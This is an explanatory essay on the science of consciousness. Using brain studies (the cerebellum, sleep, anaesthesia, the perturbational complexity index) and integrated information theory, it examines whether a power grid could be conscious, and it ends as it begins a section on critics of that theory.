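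The calculation would also be enormous. Four units can be split in two in 7 ways. The 282 neurons in the worm's network can be split in about 4 × 10⁸⁴ ways, and the 4,941 nodes of the western grid in a number of ways that has almost 1,500 digits. A shortcut for neural complexity considers only the divisions between a single unit and all the rest. It needs far fewer steps, but it misses the most important distinction because it gives 2 bits both to the separate pairs and to the connected system with different roles. *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness* describes a different method that works for large networks, but only if they are linear, meaning that effects are proportional to their causes. The flow of power between generators follows a sine curve, so this method would fit the grid only for small disturbances.

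### Is the grid merely not complex enough?

The reply that the grid is not complex enough is partly true. The grid has far fewer main parts than a human brain, and far fewer links per part. The brain would very probably score much higher on a measure that required both unity and variety, although nobody can run the full calculation for either system.

But the reply still needs a threshold, and if that threshold is a number of parts, it matters whether *C. elegans* is conscious, which is an open question. If the worm is conscious, about 300 neurons are enough, and the grid has far more parts than that. If it isn't, the threshold could be higher than the grid's number of parts, but then one still has to explain why the Internet, which has far more transistors than the grid has parts, isn't conscious either.

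One can also test the reply by imagining a bigger grid. A million copies of the US grid, joined only by thin ties, would have about 25 billion generators, more than the number of neurons in the human cortex. The entropy would rise about a millionfold, and the neural complexity would rise too. If the grid's only shortcoming were a lack of complexity in any of these senses, the bigger grid should be a much better candidate for consciousness. Few people would think so. Its parts would still affect each other in the same ways as before.

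A defender of complexity can reasonably answer that connecting grids side by side adds the wrong kind of complexity, because the weak links between them would leave each grid largely independent of the others. A measure based on the division across which a system's parts depend on one another least would support this answer. But the defender is then no longer claiming that the grid is merely not complex enough, but that its parts must depend on one another in a particular way. That is a claim about organisation, and any complexity threshold would have to apply to systems organised in that way.

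## Evidence from brains that organisation matters more than amount

Few people would think a million linked grids more likely to be conscious than one, but we can't check this intuition by asking a grid whether it experiences anything. People can report what they experienced, so brains allow a better test of whether amount matters. The useful cases are those where people lose consciousness although their brains keep plenty of neurons or activity, and those where people remain conscious despite losing a great many neurons.

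### The cerebellum

The cerebellum lies at the back of the head, beneath the rest of the brain, and is best known for coordinating movement. According to Tononi and Koch, in *Consciousness*, it contains 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons, or about 80%. (This leaves 17 billion for everything else, so the 20 billion that Koch had earlier given for the cortex alone must be too high.)

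People who lose part or nearly all of their cerebellum to a stroke or injury move clumsily and with poor timing, slur their speech and walk unsteadily, but they don't complain that their consciousness has gone or faded. If consciousness depended on the number of neurons, losing the cerebellum should damage it more than losing any other part of the brain. Damage to the brainstem, which is far smaller, typically causes immediate coma, as *Illuminating consciousness* points out.

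A few people are born without a cerebellum. Doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who came to hospital with dizziness and nausea, and whose scan showed that she had no cerebellum. She had not walked alone until she was seven, her speech had been hard to understand until she was six, and she was still unsteady on her feet. But she was awake, aware and able to talk about her symptoms. Because her brain had developed without a cerebellum, other regions may have taken over some of its work. Adults who lose the cerebellum suddenly are therefore stronger evidence.

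Damage to the cerebellum can impair planning, spatial reasoning, language and the control of emotion, as well as movement. Doctors call the cognitive and emotional effects cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. The cerebellum therefore probably influences what people experience, even though they can have experiences without it. If it also had some experience of its own, separate from the person's, it would have no way to report it, so reports can't rule this out. But nobody has a good reason to think that it does.

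The cerebellum is wired differently from the cortex. Most of its neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and receive only about four inputs each. They send signals along parallel fibres to the much larger Purkinje cells. These signal to clusters of neurons deep in the cerebellum, which send the result to other parts of the brain. The signals mostly travel in one direction, through many similar circuits that work side by side and interact little. In the cortex, an area usually sends signals back to the areas it receives them from, and many connections run over long distances. The difference is one of degree, since the cerebellum has some internal loops and exchanges signals with the cortex. According to integrated information theory, the cerebellum apparently lacks consciousness because it is divided into nearly independent circuits.

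The comparison is strong evidence against counting neurons. It is weaker evidence for any particular kind of organisation, because the cerebellum and the cortex also differ in their types of cell, their inputs and what they do. It doesn't explain the power grid either. The generators in an interconnection push and pull on each other in both directions, so the grid is less like the cerebellum in this respect than one might expect. If one-way, parallel wiring is the reason that the cerebellum doesn't produce experience, the grid must lack experience for a different reason. (This is an inference, as neuroscientists compare the cerebellum with the cortex and not with power grids.)

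Tononi (2005) gives two more examples of active tissue that doesn't seem to contribute directly to consciousness. The retina provides most of the information the brain uses for sight, but people who lose the use of their retinas as adults still have vivid visual images and dreams. The motor pathways carry the commands for everything a person says and does, but locked-in patients, who can at most glance upward, are fully conscious.

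### Energy use

A cleaner comparison is between different states of the same brain, because a person has practically the same neurons and connections asleep as awake. In non-REM sleep, when consciousness is often absent, the brain still uses about 85% as much energy as in waking, according to *Consciousness as a Physical Process Caused by the Organization of Energy in the Brain* (Pepperell, 2018). In REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, it can use as much as in waking.

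In a 2016 study of people with severe brain injuries, Stender and colleagues estimated that sustaining awareness requires at least 42% of normal cortical activity, measured by energy use. A patient just above this minimum can therefore be aware, while a healthy sleeper whose brain uses nearly twice as much energy is not.

The 85% figure shows that a high rate of energy use is not sufficient for consciousness, while the 42% figure suggests that some minimum rate is necessary, at least in human brains. Pepperell (2024) reaches the same conclusion in *Consciousness and Energy Processing in Neural Systems* and argues that how the brain organises its use of energy matters.

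The 42% figure is an average, and an injured brain may contain dead regions alongside others that work almost normally, so a whole, healthy cortex might not sustain awareness if every region ran at 42%. The 85% figure covers long stretches of sleep, and people woken from non-REM sleep sometimes report dreams, so it may include periods of experience. But if consciousness depended on the total amount of energy the brain uses, that amount should fall much further whenever a sleeper has no experience at all.

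Some epileptic seizures also leave a person unconscious while the brain's overall metabolism remains high, which shows that high metabolism isn't sufficient for consciousness. Pepperell mentions locked-in patients alongside them because these patients also have active brains without the behaviour expected of a conscious person, but they are conscious, so they don't support the point. The anaesthetic ketamine is a doubtful case. It raises the brain's metabolism and can make people unresponsive, but *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* notes that they may still have experiences.

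Robert Shulman and colleagues found that brain metabolism falls and becomes more localised as people go from waking to deep anaesthesia, and concluded that consciousness requires high metabolism throughout the brain. However, some patients have regained consciousness after a vegetative state although their metabolism remained far below normal. Consciously perceiving a stimulus may also take very little extra energy, by one estimate under 6% in primates.

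Even among human brains, which are all capable of consciousness, total energy use is a poor guide to which are conscious at a given moment. The grid's average output of 506,000 megawatts is therefore not evidence of experience.

### How the perturbational complexity index works

The best-known attempt to measure what changes in the brain is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), introduced in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013). Casali and colleagues designed it to be high only when the brain's response to a disturbance is both integrated and differentiated. It works in five steps.

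1. A coil next to the head produces a magnetic pulse. For a few hundred microseconds, a current of about 5,000 amperes flows through the coil, and its changing magnetic field induces an electric field in a small patch of cortex. The pulse bypasses the eyes and ears, and the person doesn't have to do anything.
2. Some 60 electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response for the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse, usually 150 times or more, and average the recordings so that activity unrelated to the pulse largely cancels out.
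3. A computer model estimates where in the cortex the signals came from, and a statistical test picks out the responses too large to be chance. The result is a binary matrix, a table with one row for each place in the cortex and one column for each moment. An entry is 1 if that place responded significantly at that moment, and 0 if it didn't.
4. A compression algorithm counts the blocks in the matrix, using the Lempel-Ziv method described earlier.
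5. The researchers divide the count by roughly what they would get from a random matrix of the same size and with the same share of ones. Otherwise the score would partly reflect how much of the cortex responded.

One can write the last two steps as:

$$\mathrm{PCI} = \frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H}$$

Here $c$ is the number of blocks, $L$ is the number of entries in the matrix, and $H$ is the entropy of a single entry, which depends only on the share of ones. Suppose a matrix has 100,000 entries and 10% of them are ones. Then $H$ is 0.469, and a random matrix would have about 2,820 blocks. If the actual matrix has 1,410 blocks, its PCI is 0.50. If it has 650, its PCI is 0.23. (These numbers are only an illustration, but the two scores are typical of a waking brain and a sleeping one.)

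A brain can get a low score in two ways. If its areas barely affect each other, the response stays close to the coil and soon dies away. If they affect each other strongly but all do the same thing, the response spreads widely but compresses well.

In one sleeping volunteer, Casali and colleagues found that a stronger pulse produced much more brain activity but hardly any more complexity, as measured by the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They first applied a pulse with an electric field of 90 volts per metre at the cortex while the volunteer was awake. Different areas responded at different times, and the PCI was 0.51. During non-REM sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response and a PCI of 0.21. When they raised the strength to 160 volts per metre, much of the cortex responded for a few hundred milliseconds, but in a uniform wave, and the PCI was only 0.23.

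Applying a pulse also avoids two problems discussed earlier, since random noise can score highly and correlation can arise without influence. Averaging removes most of the noise, because it is unrelated to the pulse, and the pulse must have caused any response that reliably follows it. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* gives another reason to disturb the brain instead of only recording it. Similar patterns of activity can occur with and without consciousness, and the difference may appear only in how the brain responds when pushed out of its current state.

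### What the scores show

Casali and colleagues analysed 208 measurements from 52 people, including some measurements from earlier experiments. The 32 healthy volunteers provided the reference scores, because the researchers knew when each volunteer was awake and when each had lost consciousness.

| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
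| Deep midazolam sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Lighter propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recently emerged from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, but show no purposeful behaviour. Minimally conscious patients respond purposefully to some things but can't communicate reliably.

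The waking scores don't overlap with those from sleep and anaesthesia. Changing the pulse's location or strength made no significant difference to scores in healthy people who were awake. One volunteer scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking, so a high score doesn't require responsiveness. The locked-in patients' scores support the same conclusion. But the vegetative and minimally conscious patients are only narrowly separated, with a highest score of 0.31 in the first group and a lowest score of 0.32 in the second. Casali and colleagues acknowledged that 20 patients were too few and that a pulse over damaged cortex could give a misleadingly low score.

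Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) tested the index on more people in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They first measured 150 people, some healthy and some brain-injured, who could report, sometimes only afterwards, whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error. The researchers chose the cut-off to fit these same people, so the perfect result is less impressive than it would have been in a new group.

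They then applied it to 81 patients who couldn't communicate. Of the 38 in a minimally conscious state, 36 (94.7%) scored above 0.31. Of the 43 in a vegetative state, 13 had no measurable response, 21 had low scores and 9 had high scores, in the same range as people known to be conscious.

The nine patients' high scores are the most important result for medicine and the hardest to check. These patients may have been conscious but unable to show it, or they may have been unconscious, in which case the index misclassified them. Their scores are good evidence of consciousness because they have human brains, and high scores have accompanied consciousness in other human brains. But no independent test could confirm it at the time.

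*Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review by an international group of experts, reports that later work also found vegetative patients with high scores. Some studies suggest the method can detect a recovery of consciousness before behaviour reveals it. A faster version of the index needs fewer electrodes and much less computation, and detected 91.9% of minimally conscious patients, slightly fewer than the original. *Parietal rTMS Induced Changes in Cortical Excitability* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on a fast version correlated closely with behavioural scores in minimally conscious patients. The study included only ten people, so this is weak support.

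Ziemann and colleagues also describe ways the test can go wrong. A session takes several minutes, so a patient who is conscious for only part of it may get an unclear result. A patient who dozes off can score low despite being capable of consciousness. Researchers usually stimulate several places and keep the highest score to reduce the risk of missing a patient who has this capacity. Some sedatives remain largely unstudied. *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)*, a trial protocol, notes that nobody yet knows how repeated doses of dexmedetomidine affect such measures. The protocol treats the index as a measure of the *capacity* for consciousness, which fits these limits better than treating it as a moment-to-moment detector of experience.

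### Anaesthesia and feedback

The timing of the response suggests that anaesthesia may disrupt signalling between cortical areas. In Casali and colleagues' volunteers, the complexity of the response grew at a similar rate at first, whether they were conscious or not. After about 100 milliseconds, it levelled off in the unconscious volunteers but kept growing in the conscious ones. Signals take roughly this long to spread through the cortex and return from later areas to earlier ones. The early part of the response depends mainly on tissue close to the coil, which can react strongly even under anaesthesia.

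Recordings of patients before and during surgery provide more direct evidence about feedback. UnCheol Lee, George Mashour and colleagues reported in 2013 that propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine all weakened the influence of frontal areas on parietal areas further back, while influence in the other direction largely survived. But people under ketamine may still have experiences, so weaker feedback may be a better explanation for their unresponsiveness than for any loss of consciousness.

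Another possible cause is that cortical neurons in non-REM sleep tend to fire together and then all fall silent for a moment. When activity resumes, it no longer depends on what the pulse did. Ziemann and colleagues describe similar silent periods in vegetative patients and say they accompany lower PCI. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation in Rats* found that the index also collapses in anaesthetised rats, and that what look like silent periods contribute to this. The rats' neurons could still respond, but they couldn't sustain long and varied interactions.

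Sleep and anaesthesia change the brain's chemistry as well as its organisation, but the chemical changes differ. Xenon acts on different receptors from midazolam and propofol, and sleep involves no drug. The brain's response becomes simpler in all of these states, which suggests a common effect on how brain areas interact and counts against a simple explanation based on chemistry alone. The experiments don't rule out that living, chemically active neurons are also necessary for consciousness, because every brain tested had them.

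### Seizures and synchrony

Generalised seizures suggest that widespread, coordinated brain activity is not enough for consciousness. In these seizures, abnormal activity involves both sides of the brain, and vast numbers of neurons fire in a common rhythm. By some measures the brain is more strongly coordinated than during normal wakefulness, yet people typically lose consciousness and often have no memory of the episode.

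The neurons as a whole have few possible states, like the four locked units discussed earlier. Propofol can have a similar effect. Casali and colleagues point out that coherence, a common measure of how closely brain rhythms match, can rise when propofol makes a person unconscious.

Ziemann and colleagues describe studies of epileptic discharges, bursts of abnormal brain activity that also occur in seizures. During a discharge, information flow between brain areas dropped sharply. A magnetic pulse could end the discharge early and restore the network's structure, but a sham pulse could not. The studies examined the network rather than what patients felt, but they show that strong synchrony can occur with less communication between brain areas.

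Some researchers once hoped that a particular kind of synchrony would mark consciousness, and they paid special attention to gamma rhythms, which *Consciousness* puts at 35 to 80 hertz. But *Illuminating consciousness* notes that gamma synchrony can persist under anaesthesia and in dreamless sleep. By coincidence, the power grid's 60 hertz falls within the gamma range, and its generators are synchronised over thousands of miles. If synchronised gamma rhythms were enough for consciousness, each interconnection would be conscious. The evidence from brains is a good reason to reject that criterion without relying on intuitions about grids.

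### What a PCI test of the grid would prove

Casali and colleagues designed their index for brains, and applying it to a power grid is an inference from the method, but the experiment is plausible. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage network in the Pacific Northwest, has a giant resistor near Chief Joseph Dam in Washington State. In tests of the western grid, engineers switch it on for half a second, adding a load of about 1,400 megawatts. Satellite-synchronised sensors across the network record the effects many times a second.

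One could turn these recordings into a binary matrix, with a 1 wherever and whenever the disturbance stood out from ordinary fluctuations, and then compress and normalise it. The window would have to be longer than 300 milliseconds, because such disturbances take a second or more to cross an interconnection. One would also have to choose what to measure, because the method does not specify which signal in a grid corresponds to the activity of the cortex. Frequency would probably give a low score, since a large disturbance changes it similarly across the whole interconnection, much as the strong pulse produced a uniform wave in the sleeping volunteer. Power flow along individual lines would vary much more from place to place and might give a high score.

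Suppose the grid scored 0.50, well within the range for people who are awake. In a patient, that would be strong evidence of consciousness because none of the unconscious people in Casarotto and colleagues' benchmark group scored above 0.31. Nobody knows how often unconscious grids would score above 0.31. If they all did, a high score would be no evidence that a grid was conscious. Checking would require grids already known to be conscious or unconscious, and a grid can't report an experience as a person can report a dream after waking.

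The grid's score could accurately show that the grid responds to a disturbance in a complex way without supporting the usual conclusion that the system is conscious.

*A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* describes a whole-brain simulation that had a higher PCI in a setting that resembled waking than in settings that resembled sleep or anaesthesia. This is a good sign that the model captures something about how brains work, but few people would conclude that the simulation became conscious in the waking setting.

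A low score would not show that the grid was unconscious either. The cut-off missed two of the 38 minimally conscious patients, even though it was based on data from human brains. In a grid, a low score might only mean that the researchers had picked the wrong signal or too short a window.

Someone who thinks consciousness is just complex interaction could still treat a high score as evidence of it in any system. Results from brains give this view some support, because researchers derived the index from the idea that consciousness requires integration and differentiation, and the index worked. But other theories can explain the same results. If consciousness depends on making information available throughout the brain, or on signals returning to the areas they came from, the response to a pulse should also become simpler when consciousness is lost. These theories make similar predictions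 about a sleeping brain, but they may have different implications for a power grid.

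## Integration: what integrated information theory requires

Casali and colleagues derived their index from integrated information theory (IIT), which Tononi proposed in 2004 and has since revised several times. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the latest version, and a 2026 review, *Integrated information theory*, still treats it as current.

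The index measures one sign of consciousness in human brains, while IIT is a theory of what consciousness is. Its central claim is that an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects inside a physical system. If this is right, whether the grid is conscious depends only on how its parts affect one another, so no report from the grid is needed to find out.

### From experience to physical requirements

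Neuroscientists usually start from the brain and look for activity that accompanies experience, but Albantakis and colleagues start from experience and look for properties that every conceivable experience has. They call these properties axioms, and from each they infer a requirement on physical systems, which they call a postulate. The first axiom is that experience exists, which nobody can doubt because doubting is itself an experience. For a physical thing, they take existence to mean cause-effect power, the ability to affect things and be affected by them. They then add five more axioms.

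| Axiom | What it means for an experience | What it requires of a physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for whoever has it | The system must affect itself, not just its surroundings |
| Information | It is this particular experience | The system's present state must pick out a specific past state and a specific next state |
| Integration | It is one whole | Dividing the system must destroy some of its power over itself |
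| Exclusion | It has definite contents, no more and no less | The system must have a definite set of parts, at a definite scale |
| Composition | It has a structure, such as a body lying on a bed in a room | Groups of parts inside the system must have causes and effects of their own, and these must overlap |

Albantakis and colleagues considered a sense of self, emotion, the flow of time and several other features, but left them out of IIT's requirements because an experience without them is conceivable. They also hold that any system that meets all the requirements is conscious. Under IIT, then, a conscious system doesn't need a body, goals or living cells, so the grid's lack of them doesn't count against its being conscious.

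The step from axioms to postulates is what Albantakis and colleagues call an "inference to a good explanation", not a deduction. Someone could accept that every experience is unified but deny that only a unified set of causes can produce one. The credibility of the postulates therefore depends on how well the theory explains what is known about consciousness and brains.

### A two-unit example

A simplified measure shows what integration means. Suppose there are two units, A and B, each either on or off. At every step, each copies the state the other had one step earlier. If A is now on and B is off, A must have been off and B on one step earlier. This leaves only one of four possible past states, so the present state gives 2 bits of information about the pair's joint past.

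The simplified measure is the number of these bits lost by cutting the units apart. Cutting a connection means replacing its signal with a coin toss. With both connections cut, each unit's state depends only on a coin toss and carries no information about the past. Both bits are lost, so the pair's integration is 2 bits.

Now suppose that a switch outside the system sets A, while B still copies A. A's previous state can be read from B's current state, so the pair still fixes 1 bit about its past, but its integration is zero. In IIT, the two directions of influence are cut separately, and integration is measured by the cut that makes the least difference. Here that is the cut from B to A, which loses nothing because there is no such connection. IIT uses this rule because an element must both affect the rest of a system and be affected by it to count as part of that system, and B does not affect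 A.

In the copying pair, a cut in one direction loses 1 bit and a cut in both directions loses 2. To compare cuts fairly, version 4.0 divides each loss by the largest loss that a cut of that size could cause. The results, 1/1 and 2/2, are tied, so the tie-break rule selects the cut with the larger loss. The full measure therefore also gives the pair a score of 2.

The full measure, which *System Integrated Information* introduced, covers effects as well as causes. For effects, the formula is:

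$$\varphi_e = p(s' \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s)}{p_\theta(s' \mid s)}$$

Here $s$ is the present state, and $s'$ is the next state over which the system in state $s$ has the most power. $p(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that $s$ leads to $s'$, and $p_\theta(s' \mid s)$ is the same probability after a cut $\theta$. Negative results count as zero. In the copying pair, the next state is certain before the cut and has a probability of 1/4 after it, so the result is 1 × log₂ 4, or 2. A similar formula covers causes, and the smaller of the two results is the system's integrated information, φₛ.

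To find these probabilities, one would set the system to every possible state in turn and see what followed, rather than record what it usually does. If power demand rises in the East and the West on the same mornings, this correlation therefore adds nothing to φₛ, although it adds to the mutual information between the two regions.

For the same reason, a part can contribute without being active. In a network of five units, Albantakis and colleagues found that switching one unit off changed Φ, the theory's measure of the amount of experience, only modestly from 22.26. When they fixed the unit off, so that nothing could switch it on, Φ fell to 3.35. A neuron that is silent but able to fire still affects what could happen next, whereas a disabled one doesn't. The equivalent in the grid would be a generator that is spinning but supplying no power, compared with one that is disconnected. A perfectly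 steady grid could therefore still meet the requirements, even though a recording of it would have almost no entropy.

### Feed-forward networks

When B copies A, the two form the smallest feed-forward network, one in which signals pass from one layer to the next and never return. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch explain why no such network can be conscious as a whole, however large it is. The outside world determines the state of the input layer, and nothing in the network affects that layer, so it can't be part of an integrated system. Once the input layer is excluded, the same reasoning excludes the next layer, and so on through the network.

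Yet a feed-forward network can do the same job as one with feedback. Suppose a network with loops takes ten steps to turn an input into an answer. An engineer could build ten copies in a row, each passing its results to the next instead of back to itself. The row would give the same answers but have ten times as many parts. Tononi and Koch conclude that a feed-forward network could in principle match the behaviour of a human brain, within some limit on the number of steps, without experiencing anything. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, call such systems true "zombies", a philosophers' term for beings that act as if conscious but have no experience.

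Albantakis and colleagues give an example small enough to calculate in full. Three devices each count coins at a tollbooth and open the gate after the eighth. Each has three on/off units and passes through eight states in a cycle, so the devices behave identically. They differ only in which units affect which. Two of the devices each form a single whole, with a φₛ of 2. In the third, one unit flips with every coin. It affects the other two units, but they don't affect it, so the device as a whole has a φₛ of zero and breaks up into three tiny systems, each with a very low Φ.

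No test of the devices' behaviour could confirm that they differ in consciousness. Tononi and Koch answer that researchers should first test the theory on people and then extrapolate to cases they can't test directly. This is a reasonable way to use a well-supported theory, but going from a brain to a coin counter is a very large extrapolation.

### Being a whole and having much experience

The two integrated coin counters have the same φₛ, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other only 3.64. In version 4.0 of the theory, φₛ determines which sets of parts form a conscious whole, while Φ measures how much experience each whole has. Version 3.0 used the maximum of Φ for both purposes.

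To calculate Φ, one first finds the groups of units within the whole that have irreducible causes and effects of their own, called distinctions. One then finds the overlaps between these causes and effects, called relations. Φ is the sum of the integrated information values of all the distinctions and relations.

Networks of the same size can have very different values of Φ. Albantakis and colleagues connected six slightly noisy units in a ring, so that each copied the one before it. The ring formed a single whole with a φₛ of 1.74, but its Φ was only 7.65, because only single units had causes and effects of their own. Another network of six units had many cross-connections, and its units responded to different combinations of inputs. It had 27 distinctions, over 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452. A power grid could therefore be conscious under IIT and still have very little experience.

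### Exclusion

Many overlapping sets of parts can have some integration, but under the exclusion postulate, only the set with the highest φₛ among them is conscious. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, a network of six units has a φₛ of 0.15, but four of its units alone have a φₛ of 0.27, so the four, rather than the six, form a conscious whole. One then sets these four aside and looks for the next maximum among the remaining units.

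Exclusion explains why a conversation doesn't create an additional mind. Two people who are talking affect each other, so the pair has some integration. But each brain has far more integration by itself, so each person has an experience and the pair does not. Tononi and Koch apply the same reasoning to the population of the United States. They defend exclusion as a form of Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more entities than necessary. If a neuron's effects are already attributed to one system, attributing them to a larger, overlapping system as well would count them twice.

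The rule has some surprising consequences. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if these fibres gradually became less effective, at some point a minimal further change would suddenly split one experience into two. This would happen when the integration of the whole brain fell below that of each half. In the 2014 preprint of *Consciousness*, they also consider the reverse. If a device linked two people's brains closely enough, a single new mind would replace the original two.

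Exclusion also affects what exists. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* explains that under IIT, a system that isn't a maximum does not "truly exist", and at best exists from the perspective of some other conscious being. If the grid isn't a maximum, the theory implies that the grid does not exist in itself and that only the smaller wholes inside it do.

### Choosing the scale

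An observer can describe the same set of atoms as molecules, cells or brain regions, and measure their activity every microsecond or every minute. According to IIT, the right units, states and time step are those that give the highest φₛ, so the choice isn't up to the observer. For human consciousness, Tononi and Koch expect the highest value at the scale of neurons, or small groups of them, over roughly 100 milliseconds, rather than molecules over nanoseconds.

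A coarser scale can have a higher φₛ than a finer one, even though it leaves out detail, because fine parts are often noisy and noise lowers φₛ. Suppose that each of 100 cells in a group responds correctly to a signal 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of the group will respond correctly about 97% of the time. Treating the group as one unit can therefore increase φₛ.

A group qualifies as a unit only if it is more integrated than any smaller system made from its parts. A hundred cells that never affected one another would fail this test, however reliable their majority was.

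Seth and colleagues showed that an earlier version of Φ could change when someone described the same network with different variables. Choosing the scale with the highest φₛ answers this objection in principle, because the highest value determines which description to use. But it also makes the calculation much harder, since one has to repeat it for every possible description.

### The Internet

Tononi and Koch's conclusion about the Internet depends on the scale of the units considered. They suspect that an ordinary computer doesn't form a large conscious whole. Each transistor connects directly to only a few others, so they expect the computer to break up into many tiny systems with very little integration, operating at the speed of its clock. They add in the preprint that if transistors are the right units, connecting computers to one another wouldn't create a large whole either.

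Tononi and Koch imagine an Internet in which computers make one another more or less likely to be on. If each computer counted as a single unit, this Internet could in principle form a large conscious whole.

The imagined Internet is more like a power grid than the real Internet is. Computers mostly pass on messages without changing whether other computers are on, whereas the generators in a grid constantly speed each other up and slow each other down.

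### Applying the requirements to the grid

Neither Albantakis and colleagues nor Tononi and Koch discuss power grids in these papers, so applying their requirements to one is an inference from the theory. The grid has cause-effect power over itself, because the angle of each rotor affects how its neighbours accelerate. Since this influence runs in both directions, the argument that excludes feed-forward networks doesn't exclude the grid.

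It is harder to say how specific this power is. Governors and operators bring the frequency back towards 60 hertz whether it was too high or too low, so the corrected frequency is a poor guide to what it was a few minutes earlier. φₛ falls when many past states lead to the same present one. Over a second or so, before the corrections take full effect, the grid's state is a much better guide to its past. The grid might therefore have more integration at short time scales than at long ones.

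The US grid as a whole is unlikely to be a maximum of integrated information. The ties between the interconnections are weak, so cutting them would make little difference relative to the most that such a cut could make. IIT is designed to detect weak points like these. A single interconnection is a better candidate, but it also has weak points, where only a few lines join neighbouring regions.

The direct pull between generators is a stronger reason to consider the grid a whole than the presence of a control centre. In another of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, five units communicate only through a sixth, central one. The six don't form one whole, and instead the central unit forms a pair with one of the others while the remaining four stay separate. The central unit is a bottleneck for the outer units' many different states, which makes specific causes and effects harder to preserve.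 If plants influenced one another only through a control room, the grid would probably break up in a similar way.

The control room operators couldn't be parts of a conscious grid either. Each operator's brain is presumably far more integrated within itself than it is with the machines, so exclusion would keep the operators separate from the grid, just as it keeps two people in conversation separate from each other.

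This leaves many candidates inside an interconnection, including a region, a pair of neighbouring generators and a circuit in an electronic meter. The choice of units also changes which parts count as connected. A typical junction has only two or three lines, but if generators are the units, each one affects almost every other through the network, though often only slightly. Some choices don't fit the mathematics. Version 4.0 assumes that the units' next states are independent of one another, given their current states. The power flows at a junction can't be independent, because inflow must equal outflow at every moment. Rotors are more suitable units, because each has its own inertia.

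Even if an interconnection were a maximum, its Φ might be low. Tononi and Koch report simulations in which integration stayed low when connections were weak or the network was too uniform. Generators differ in size and fuel, but most respond to a change in frequency in much the same way, unlike the specialised units in the network with a Φ of 11,452.

### Why nobody can calculate the answer

To find out which candidate is the maximum, one would have to calculate φₛ for each of them. Suppose that the 4,941 nodes in Watts and Strogatz's map of the western grid are the units. Each node can go on either side of a division, which gives 2⁴⁹⁴¹ arrangements. Swapping the two sides produces the same division, so one halves this number, and then subtracts the one case in which all the nodes are on the same side:

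$$2^{4940} - 1 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{1487}$$

If a computer had checked a billion billion divisions every second since the Big Bang, it would have checked about 4 × 10³⁵ by now.

Those divisions cover only one candidate, the whole western grid, in one state and at one scale. IIT also requires testing cuts in each direction and cuts into more than two parts, then repeating the search for every smaller group of nodes and at every other scale. Researchers would also need to know how the grid would behave in every possible state, including those that would black out much of the West. Engineers could model this behaviour instead of running experiments, but that wouldn't reduce the number of divisions to check.

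Albantakis and colleagues accept that a full analysis is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units. They and others are working on ways to approximate φₛ and to set limits on its value. A limit might be enough to show that the grid as a whole isn't conscious, since that requires only finding a part whose φₛ is higher than the whole's could be.

Noise might prevent the grid as a whole from being conscious. Suppose that each of the 4,941 nodes is either on or off, and that even someone who knew the state of the entire western grid could predict each node's next state with at most 99% confidence. The chance of predicting them all correctly would then be at most 0.99⁴⁹⁴¹, or about 3 × 10⁻²². The formula for φₑ multiplies this probability by a logarithm that can't be larger than the number of one-way connections a cut could break, which is at most about 24 million. The φₛ of the whole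 would therefore be less than 10⁻¹⁴. A pair of units that copied each other with 99% reliability would have a φₛ of 1.93, and even a pair that affected each other very weakly could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁴, so the whole would not be a maximum and would not be conscious.

This argument works only at the scale of individual nodes. If one could treat the western grid as 20 regions, each 99% predictable, the probability at the front of the formula would be about 0.82, and noise would no longer exclude the whole grid. Whether regions qualify as units depends on whether each is more integrated than any of its own parts, which nobody has calculated. The argument could also exclude brains, since a cortex with billions of neurons, each 99% predictable, would have a far lower probability than the grid. Albantakis and colleagues say that neurons are thought to interact in a nearly deterministic way when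 background conditions are well controlled. Anyone who used noise to exclude the grid would have to show that neurons, or groups of them, are reliable enough that noise doesn't exclude the cortex too.

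## Does integrated information theory make power grids conscious?

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) rarely discuss power grids, but some of its critics do. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021) argued in *The integrated information theory of consciousness: A case of mistaken identity* that anyone who accepts IIT must count large power grids as conscious, along with gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks. They see this as a reason to reject IIT and complain that its supporters accept this conclusion instead.

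### What Merker and colleagues claim

The "mistaken identity" in the title refers to equating consciousness with integrated information. Merker and colleagues think Φ measures how effectively a network of differentiated parts passes information around the whole network. They argue that a network could do this very well without experiencing anything.

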